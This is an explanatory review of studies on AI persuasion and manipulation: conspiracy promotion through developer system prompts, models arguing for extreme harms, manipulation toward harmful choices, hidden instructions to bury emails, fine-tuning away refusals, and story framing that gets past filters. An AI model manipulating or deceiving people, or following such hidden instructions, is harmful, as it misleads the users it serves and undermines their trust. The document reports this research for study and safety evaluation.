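Cheng and You (2025) report the most favourable result for reasoning models in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. They based their experiments on Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what evidence to reveal.

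Suppose 30% of a dealer's cars are good, and a buyer will take a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. If the dealer reveals the condition of every car, 30% will sell. The dealer could instead commission an inspection that passes every good car and three in seven of the bad ones. Then 60% of the cars pass, and the buyer accepts them all because half of them are good. Sales double, even though the buyer knows how the inspection works and the dealer says nothing false.

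A reasoning model might be good at planning what to reveal and when. Over three rounds, DeepSeek-R1 raised its target's support for a claim by an average of 1.27 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.62 for GPT-4o. With only one round, the gains were 0.23, 0.14 and 0.06, respectively.

However, the target was a small Llama model, and the study's 45 human participants only read transcripts and judged whether the target's changes of position were reasonable. R1's gain also varied from 1.06 to 1.81 across three target models, a wider range than the gap between R1 and GPT-4o. R1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its use of reasoning, so DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base as R1, would have been a better comparison.

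#### Switching reasoning on and off

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) made the cleaner comparison by testing models with reasoning switched on and off. The targets were again AI models. In the main task, one model tried to talk another out of a correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

When the persuader reasoned privately and sent only its argument, its success rate fell by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, but rose by 1.7 for a Hunyuan model. The researchers suggest that reasoning may have led the models to include conflicting points in their arguments.

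Sending the chain of thought along with the argument raised success by 21 points on average. To find out why, the researchers replaced the chain with other material:

| What the target saw besides the argument | Targets that switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
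| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Padding did nearly as well as real reasoning, and repetition did better, so most of the gain came from length. Content also mattered somewhat, because arguments were less convincing with reasoning from a different model than with no reasoning.

People presumably wouldn't be fooled by a page of random tokens, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about human persuasion. But if AISI's explanation is right, when reasoning models write longer answers in an experiment, the extra length could make them more persuasive even if their reasoning has no effect. A fair test would compare how well one model persuades people with its reasoning on and off, keeping the length and number of claims the same.

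Reasoning helped targets more consistently than it helped persuaders. Targets that reasoned before answering were 3.4 percentage points less likely to give up a correct answer when they saw only the argument, and 10.4 percentage points less likely when they also saw the persuader's reasoning.

### Experiments before real elections

AISI's participants discussed policies, which many people have no firm opinion about. Separate experiments tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates shortly before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland.

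In the American experiment, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Science in Poland. That is about four times the measured effect of traditional advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. In Canada, more than 1,500 voters talked to chatbots supporting Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in the week before the 2025 election, and the effect was nearly three times as large as in the United States. More than 2,100 people took part in Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that shifts among opposition voters often reached 10 points or more.

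The Canadian experiment also found that stopping the chatbot from using facts and data cut its effect by more than half. This supports AISI's explanation with a direct intervention instead of a correlation, though Chen and colleagues point out that banning facts may make a model worse at arguing in other ways.

About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, also reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. One would expect a smaller effect in the United States, where both candidates were very familiar to voters. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real campaigns. Real voters might be less guarded if they didn't know this, but they might also leave the conversation, since they hadn't agreed to take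 part.

### How long the effects last

About a third of the American effect remained after a month, compared with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect in AISI's 2025 project.

The 2026 project has a much longer follow-up. In September, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

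Some of the shift lasted for months, which is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But most of the effect had faded by then, so timing would matter a great deal to a campaign. A conversation in the last week before an election could still have much of its effect on polling day, while one the previous spring would probably have very little.

### Outside the experiment

The contests took place entirely in text, which suits AI, whereas a canvasser on a doorstep can use tone of voice and facial expression and doesn't have to type. The software stopped people from pasting in prepared material or typing while they waited for a reply. These rules kept participants from using AI-generated text, but they also slowed down the human persuaders, and speed was central to the result. A professional with a file of ready-made answers might do better.

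Every human persuader was also a stranger to the person they tried to convince. Much real-world persuasion happens between friends, or between patients and doctors they already trust, and an AI that is more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than a friend or a trusted doctor.

Getting people to listen may be a bigger obstacle for a real campaign. The researchers paid volunteers to take part and assigned them a topic. Few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes discussing a policy they hadn't chosen with a chatbot that sends nearly 300 words at a time. The conditions that made AI most persuasive are therefore hard to reproduce, and a less persuasive message that reaches far more people could have more influence overall. However, many people already talk to chatbots every week, and AISI's experiments did not test whether the small effect left by one conversation would build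 up over many.

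## Chatbots told to argue for conspiracy theories

In AISI's contests, the models argued for policies on which informed people disagree. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could also persuade people of claims that are almost certainly false. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, most of the models raised belief in a conspiracy theory when arguing for it about as much as they lowered belief when arguing against it. The researchers did not have to jailbreak these models.

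Two protections worked at least partly. One was an instruction to state only accurate information, but a person misusing the model can leave it out if they write the model's instructions. The other was whatever safeguards OpenAI had built into GPT-5.2, which usually argued against a conspiracy theory when told to promote it.

### How the experiments worked

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 continued. Firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many other ways, so including them would have made it harder to compare raising belief with lowering it. An automatic fact-checker classified 91% of the chosen theories as false and 2% as true.

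Software then randomly assigned each participant to a model that argued either for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions for both sides allowed the model to invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The median conversation lasted five to ten minutes, depending on the experiment. The experiments had no control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something else.

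The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and the fourth used four newer models.

| Model | Belief change when arguing for the theory | Belief change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safety training removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
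| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The newer models shifted people's beliefs more than GPT-4o did. They also wrote about twice as much per conversation as the standard GPT-4o, which fits AISI's finding that volume matters. However, the participants in the fourth experiment were also about a decade younger than those in the first two. Lying more did not obviously help, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest share of false claims of the three and the largest effect when arguing for a conspiracy theory.

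Participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether the chatbot argued for or against a conspiracy theory, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political identification, religiosity and age were not reliably associated with how easily participants were persuaded.

#### Trust in the chatbot

People did not trust generative AI less after a chatbot misled them. In the first experiment, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot had promoted the theory, and by 0.37 among those whose chatbot had argued against it. The difference is small, and in the second experiment it fell just short of statistical significance.

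Participants in the first experiment also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed. They rated the two sides as about equally unbiased.

The findings about these ratings are less certain than those about changes in belief. An analysis that pooled all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, found that people rated the debunking model higher. That contradicts the first two experiments, yet the paper's discussion still describes the promoting model as better liked.

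#### Correcting the false belief

Everyone who had talked to a model promoting a conspiracy theory then read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. This lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour, rose to 99% after talking to GPT-4o, and ended at 10%.

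So the new beliefs were not hard to correct, but few victims of a real campaign would get a correction like this one. It came within minutes, from a model that had the whole earlier conversation and the persuader's secret instructions. Costello and colleagues had to correct all participants before they left, so the experiments can't show how long an uncorrected belief would last.

### Why no jailbreak was needed

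For the first experiment, FAR.AI fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove nearly all its refusals while keeping its other abilities. The second experiment used the ordinary model that OpenAI sold at the time. If OpenAI's safeguards covered this kind of request, the ordinary model should have refused much more often than the fine-tuned one.

The standard model, with its default safeguards, and the fine-tuned model both tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. The fine-tuned model raised belief by 1.7 points more than the standard one, but this difference could easily be due to chance, especially as the researchers recruited the two groups separately. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, also with their default safeguards, complied in 97%, 94% and 88% of conversations.

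Someone who wanted to promote conspiracy theories with these models would therefore not have needed to jailbreak them. By contrast, even easily jailbroken models refuse nearly every direct request for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

The instruction to mislead was in the system prompt, the text in which a developer tells a model how to behave and which users normally don't see. The participants asked for nothing harmful. A filter that looks only for malicious users would miss this kind of misuse, because the malicious party runs the chatbot.

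### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers gave standard GPT-4o the same task but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, while the effect of promoting a theory fell by roughly two thirds. The researchers treat this experiment as exploratory because they did not preregister it separately.

The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model did not do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The average over all conversations is

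average change = c × a + (1 − c) × b

where c is the share in which the model complied, a is the change in belief when it did, and b is the change when it did not. With an average of 4.55, c = 0.852 and b = −14.4, a comes to about 7.8 points. The standard model's average had been 11.9. Weaker arguments therefore explain about four points of the fall, and the model's failure to argue for the theory explains about three. The paper's discussion gives most of the credit to non-compliance, but on these figures the two mattered about equally.

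#### Misleading people with true statements

Nearly eight points is still a considerable effect from a model that is trying to be accurate. The researchers attribute it to paltering, using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot could truthfully tell someone who doubts the moon landing that NASA erased its original tapes of the Apollo 11 moonwalk, but leave out that recordings of the broadcast survive.

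In all three GPT-4o experiments, most of the models' claims for the conspiracy theories were accurate. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, the two unconstrained versions raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points. Checking claims one at a time won't catch this kind of persuasion, since each claim may be accurate.

Lies did seem to make the model more persuasive here, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra false claims did not do so in AISI's earlier political experiments. The topics may explain the difference. Both sides of a policy debate usually have plenty of accurate facts to draw on, but a false conspiracy theory has far fewer, so a model that can't invent evidence has less to offer.

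#### When the misuser writes the instructions

GPT-4o was instructed in the same system prompt to promote the theory and to be accurate. Anyone writing such a prompt can leave out the accuracy instruction or replace it with permission to lie, as the researchers did in the other experiments.

Researchers in Australia showed that a dishonest developer would have met little resistance from most leading models. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025), they used system instructions to try to make five models give false health information. Four gave false answers every time, with invented sources, and only Claude resisted in most cases, according to The Daily Star's *Can AI chatbots easily be misused to spread credible health misinformation?* Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025)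 notes that the models are widely available and that any business can adapt them.

An instruction to be truthful is still useful to an honest developer. A health charity, for example, could use one to stop its chatbot from exaggerating, with no apparent loss in the chatbot's ability to correct false beliefs. To stop a dishonest developer, the company that trains the model has to put the constraint where its customers can't edit it, such as in the model's training. This doesn't work for open-weight models if users can remove the constraint with further training.

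### GPT-5.2's resistance

The fourth experiment instructed GPT-5.2 and three other models to make people more confident in a conspiracy theory, and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and people who talked to it became 14.0 points less confident in the theory.

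Costello and colleagues describe this as refusing almost entirely, which slightly overstates it, since the model complied about one time in five. The result still shows that a leading model can have a safeguard of this kind and remain persuasive. It doesn't show how OpenAI achieved this or whether OpenAI intended it.

The extent of over-refusal is also unknown. Some conspiracies are real, as Watergate was, and a novelist or debating coach may have good reason to want a one-sided case. Because only 2% of the theories were rated true, the experiment can't show whether GPT-5.2 responds to a claim being false or merely to it sounding like a conspiracy theory.

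### Does truth have an advantage?

The experiments give little sign that chatbots change beliefs more, on average, when they argue for the truth, even though there is more good evidence for it. The effects of debunking and promoting conspiracy theories did not differ significantly in the first two experiments. In the fourth, Gemini was better at debunking, while Claude and Grok were slightly better at promoting. Truth had a clear advantage only when the model's instructions or its own safeguards favoured it.

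Debunking produced large changes of mind more often than promotion did. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the promoting group. Debunking led a minority to largely abandon the theory, whereas promotion more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it. The pattern was the same in the later experiments. Some of the gap may come from the scale, because the average starting point was 55 and people had slightly more room to move down than up.

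#### What people would share

The strongest evidence for an advantage comes from what participants said they would post. In the fourth experiment, they wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Debunking cut the proportion of people who would share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points, and raised the proportion who would share one against it by 22.2 points.

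Promotion had much less effect. The share willing to publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 percentage points after talking to Claude and 8.5 after talking to Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant, and there was no clear change with Gemini. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking shifted willingness to post about three times as much as promotion did. The paper also gives a ratio of 28 to 1 for all conversations, but that includes GPT-5.2's many refusals to promote anything, so it is weak evidence of how people treat true and false claims.

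People may be more careful about what they share under their own names than about what they privately believe, though nobody in the experiment actually posted anything. Costello and colleagues point to earlier research in which sharing falsehoods damaged people's reputations. Such caution would slow the spread of a false belief from person to person, but not a campaign that runs its own accounts and talks to each target directly.

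#### People who already know the answer

Everyone in these experiments was unsure to begin with, and being right may help a chatbot persuade people least when they are unsure. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss science, logic and probability questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer. On the questions students were least sure about, whether the model was right made no significant difference to how often it persuaded them. On the first question they discussed, which was always one they had answered with high confidence, the model persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

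Knowledge therefore offers some protection, but not much. In another of their experiments, the model argued against correct answers that participants held with 95% confidence on average. When participants never found out whether its earlier advice had been right, it talked 38–48% of them out of the correct answer. It did no worse with people it had misled four times in a row than with people it had always advised well.

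### Will models attempt harmful persuasion?

Conspiracy theories are a fairly mild test, but it would be unethical to run the same experiment with recruitment to a terrorist group and see how many participants want to join. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring only whether a model tries to persuade. Several researchers worked on both this study and the conspiracy experiment.

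The Attempt to Persuade Eval has 600 statements in six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and extreme harms such as mass murder and torture. The model being tested is told to persuade a user of a statement. The "user" is a second AI playing someone who starts out strongly opposed, so no person is exposed to the arguments. A third AI judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade, meaning that its apparent goal is to shape someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works. These judgements matched human ones in 84% of a sample chosen to include difficult cases.

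Nearly all the models tried to persuade the user of nearly everything outside the extreme category. On extreme harms, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini almost always refused, while Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade about 30% of the time and GPT-4o tried for 59 of 100 statements. Yet GPT-4o refused all 100 direct requests for help with the same acts. Its safety training covered helping someone commit a crime much more reliably than persuading someone else to commit one.

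Removing GPT-4o's safeguards did matter for these topics, raising attempts to argue for mass murder, for instance, from 48% to 93%. A jailbreak has a large effect on requests that a model sometimes refuses, but it changes little for conspiracy theories because the model already complies.

#### Results from 2026

The researchers told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about the problem and repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a plainer prompt that didn't mention research, it still complied with 75% of requests.

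Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the extreme topics at the low reasoning setting and about 25% at the high one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting, so more reasoning helped only the model whose safeguards were otherwise weak. The opposite happened with robustness to altered images, where models with stronger defences gained more.

Despite the progress on extreme topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories, or for undermining human control, only 15–20% of the time. *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs*, a five-week student project by Begmuratov, found that four open-weight models argued for conspiracy theories in 85–100% of cases. GPT-5.2's resistance therefore looks like a real change from GPT-5.1, although the two tests differ.

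Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, asked six ordinary chatbot apps to write false health claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. ChatGPT and Claude wrote none in 90 requests each. Grok complied with 19 of 30 direct requests, and Copilot and Meta AI with 14 each. Gemini refused all 30 direct requests but complied with 58 of 60 that asked for the same thing through a character or a story.

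Claude had a perfect score here, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a 97% compliance rate in the conspiracy experiment. The two studies used different models and topics, and they also gave the models instructions in different ways. The health researchers typed their requests into the public app, while Costello and colleagues wrote the system prompt. A model may follow a developer's instructions even if it refuses similar requests from the public.

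### Why willingness and success need separate tests

A measured change in belief depends both on whether the model attempts the task and on how well it argues. GPT-5.2 was persuasive but mostly declined the task, so its average of −14.0 points could be mistaken for incompetence if seen alone. A developer can train a model to refuse such tasks, but making it argue badly would also harm its legitimate uses, including debunking.

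Success rates can also be too low for an experiment to detect and still matter at scale. If a campaign holds N conversations, the model makes an attempt in a share w of them, and a share s of those attempts succeed, the expected number of people persuaded is

N × w × s

Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 persuades someone to join a violent group. A trial with 1,000 participants would probably find no effect. But in a million conversations, a model that complies 90% of the time would produce about 90 recruits, and a model that complies 1% of the time would produce about one.

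The Attempt to Persuade Eval scores only whether a model tries to persuade. Weak and strong arguments count the same because its AI judge could not reliably grade finer differences in persuasive effort. The simulated user's replies also don't show how a real person would respond. A model that argues for violence when told to may never do so unprompted.

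## Google DeepMind's tests for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 participants to measure how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques (its propensity) and how much it changed people's beliefs and actions (its efficacy). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports that Gemini often influenced people more than written material did, but that the amount of manipulative language it used was a poor predictor of its influence.

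Rules on manipulation and persuasion are hard to write. DeepMind has set a provisional danger threshold for manipulation, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a frontier risk in 2025, and EU law bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

### How the studies worked

DeepMind's researchers count exploiting a person's biases and misrepresenting information as manipulation. They consider manipulation a harmful process even when it fails, but they consider its outcome harmful only if people's beliefs or actions change to their disadvantage. They measured the process by the model's propensity to manipulate and used efficacy as a stand-in for the outcome.

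Google DeepMind recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each person considered a question in one of three domains, gave an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave another after learning more. Participants then received two requests that tested whether they would act on their view.

| Domain | Participants | Question | Request without money | Request with money |
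|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 3,603 | Whether to support a national policy | Sign a petition | Donate some of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | 3,309 | How to split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Talk to a financial adviser | Invest an extra bonus in the chosen split |
| Health | 3,189 | Which of two supplements to prefer | Talk to a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial supply |

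In the US, the bonus for the policy task was $3 and the extra bonus for the finance task was $1. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented, but as far as the participants knew, the stakes were real.

About a third of the participants read a set of cards instead of talking to an AI. The rest exchanged at least five messages with one of two versions of Gemini. Both versions had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, but one was told not to invent information or deceive anyone, while the other was told to use particular manipulative cues. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison shows Gemini's effect beyond that of one-sided reading.

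### Efficacy

These percentages come from the published counts. "Changed sides" includes only people who initially opposed the view that the cards or Gemini promoted.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
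| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini's effect on behaviour was smaller than its effect on opinions. It significantly increased investment in the finance task and petition signing in the policy task (from 34% to 39–40%), but not donations or either health request.

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which can make an effect look larger than the percentages do. In the finance task, 327 people changed sides after talking to the manipulative Gemini and 175 did not, so the odds were 327/175, or 1.87. For the cards, the odds were 153/282, or 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87/0.54, about 3.4, but people were only 1.85 times as likely to change sides with Gemini as with the cards.

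The choice of comparison also affects how the domains rank. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone moved at least half the remaining distance towards the end of the scale they already favoured. The manipulative Gemini strengthened the beliefs of 49% of eligible participants in finance and 59% in health. But the odds ratio relative to the cards was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health, because the cards strengthened 17% of beliefs in finance and 58% in health.

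AI was least effective in health, but this may be due as much to the cards as to Gemini. The health cards were written as reviews from a focus group, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also found Gemini less knowledgeable and more repetitive about health.

Results for India differed significantly from those for the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more likely to act on their views about health and policy, although their beliefs strengthened less often. These comparisons combined people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards, so they show that the populations responded differently to the tasks, but not that one was more vulnerable to AI.

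### Propensity

Another AI model checked Gemini's messages for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning another group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of messages from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of messages from the version given only a hidden goal. The researchers ran this check only for the policy studies, where they had tested that model.

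The judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of mostly borderline cases. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, though the gap between the two versions is probably real.

#### Why more cues need not mean more influence

If each message independently had the stated chance of containing a cue, five messages from Gemini would contain at least one cue 84% of the time for the manipulative version (1 − 0.697⁵) and 37% of the time for the other. Yet in the policy studies, the two versions changed the minds of 49% and 46% of people, a difference that was not significant.

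One possible reason is that some cues backfire and cancel out the effects of others. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. But these are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

Gemini may also have done most of its persuading without the cues, because both versions argued for one side, and AISI's contests showed how much a large supply of mostly accurate information can shift opinion. The list of cues leaves out flattery and the misleading use of facts, although the study's definition of manipulation includes misrepresentation.

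Instructions to manipulate did make a difference in some tasks, raising the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55% in health and the share whose beliefs strengthened from 42% to 49% in finance. The cause is unclear because nobody counted cues in those conversations. The evidence supports measuring propensity and efficacy separately, but it doesn't show that manipulative tactics are useless.

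### A smaller experiment with harmful choices

Participants in DeepMind's tests could change their minds without making a worse choice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Each of the 233 participants worked through three imagined situations, either financial (such as buying a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a conflict with a close friend). The harmful financial options included a product that didn't exist and a cheap one with costly subscription fees.

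Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral version of the model tried to help them. A manipulative version earned imaginary points for steering them towards a particular harmful option, and a third version had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

| Version of GPT-4o | Harmful shifts, financial | Harmful shifts, emotional |
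|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures (35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the manipulative one), but the reported effect size matches the figures in the table.

The list of tactics did not increase harmful shifts, which resembles DeepMind's policy result. However, even the plain manipulative version had the participant's personality scores and instructions to reason about their beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities, so the experiment doesn't establish that a hidden goal alone is enough.

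Most people did not seem to notice the manipulation. In the financial group, 86.8% of those who talked to the plain manipulative version found it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral version. Only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, rising to 28.9% when GPT-4o had the list of tactics. The tactics GPT-4o used most were pleasant, such as making the person feel good. None of DeepMind's eight cues covers these, so there could be a good deal of manipulation even when the cue count is low.

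#### Comparing the effects

Sabour and colleagues measure the size of an effect with Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who shifted in the two groups. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The formula allows a rough comparison when applied to the share of DeepMind's participants who changed sides.

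| | Akbulut and colleagues | Sabour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10,101 | 233 |
| Comparison group | One-sided cards | Neutral AI assistant |
| What counts as a shift | Moving to the promoted side | Moving to a harmful option |
| Apparent stakes | Small bonuses | None |
| Effect of the manipulative version (*h*) | Finance 0.6, policy 0.4, health 0.2 | Financial 0.68, emotional 0.68 |

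The financial effects look similar but measure different things. The neutral assistant actively helped people, moving 31.7% of financial decisions towards the good option, compared with 5.3% for the manipulative version. Part of the gap therefore comes from good advice that the manipulated participants never received. DeepMind compared Gemini with cards that pushed in the same direction, which is a stricter comparison.

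DeepMind's estimates are also much more precise. Sabour and colleagues had about 39 people in each of six groups and analysed each person's three decisions as separate samples, which can exaggerate statistical certainty. The effect they found is too large to dismiss as chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Their study remains the better evidence that a chatbot can lead people to prefer options that are bad for them, at least when they lose nothing by choosing them.

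### Do models have a stable tendency to manipulate?

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) examined whether some models are manipulative by nature, in which case a developer could test for it once. The study ran 13,590 scenarios across six tasks on six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with other models or scripts in place of people. In one task, the model sold a product that might have known defects. In another, it argued for a false claim to a jury of AI models.

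The researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of the first five tasks, under instructions that permitted it. They then compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's ranks in two tasks and n is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The coefficient averaged 0.055 over the ten pairs of tasks. For the debate and sales pair it was −0.54, and the most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales.

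With only six models, the correlation for any one pair means little, since unrelated rankings often produce values as far from zero as −0.54. The average is better evidence. A strong general tendency should have raised it well above 0.055, but a weak one could have gone undetected.

The tasks also measured different things. The debate score was how far the jury's beliefs moved, which is closer to efficacy than propensity. In another task, the score was how little a model contributed to a shared pot, which is selfish but not necessarily manipulative. These differences in scoring may explain some of the disagreement between rankings.

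#### What changed the models' behaviour

Zaman and colleagues varied the instructions, the incentives and how much manipulation helped a model succeed. This last factor mattered most when a task gave models a reason to distort facts, while instructions or real penalties mattered most when it gave them a reason to misrepresent what they would do. Merely telling a model that its performance counted had little effect.

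They then predicted the result of a new task, in which a model sorted a manager's email under a hidden instruction to bury messages on a certain topic. As predicted, permission or prohibition had the largest effect, about six times the effect of the number of messages to bury.

Some models did behave consistently in certain ways. Claude almost never buried the messages, even when it had permission. Llama 3.3 70B, the only non-reasoning model, still buried about a fifth of them when explicitly forbidden to treat the topic differently. It had also largely ignored penalties for lying in a bargaining task. So models may have stable ways of responding to rules even if they have no general level of manipulativeness. A good result in one task still gives developers only weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

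### How the results enter company rules

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to the capabilities for which it sets danger thresholds. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, the threshold covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". These changes must also result in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

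Efficacy studies are directly relevant to this threshold, and the cards give roughly the comparison it requires. If early tests suggest that a model is close to a threshold, DeepMind assesses it further and plans a response. A model that reaches the threshold needs a documented safety case before external release. King (2026) confirms in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that DeepMind used these methods to evaluate Gemini 3 Pro, but cautions that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

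The framework doesn't specify how large a change in belief would meet its threshold, which it labels exploratory. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticizes the framework as a whole for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. This is a particular problem for manipulation, because the choice of topic or comparison group can greatly change the test results.

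#### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI's original safety framework included persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would deal with it elsewhere, through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability must now meet five criteria before the company tracks it:

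1. There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability in a way that closely tracks the potential for harm.
3. The harm could be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm would be new, in that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
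5. The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI did not specify in the announcement which criteria persuasion failed. The last criterion is an obvious candidate, because influence usually builds slowly and people can change their minds again. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had also left persuasion off its list of risks that need more research.

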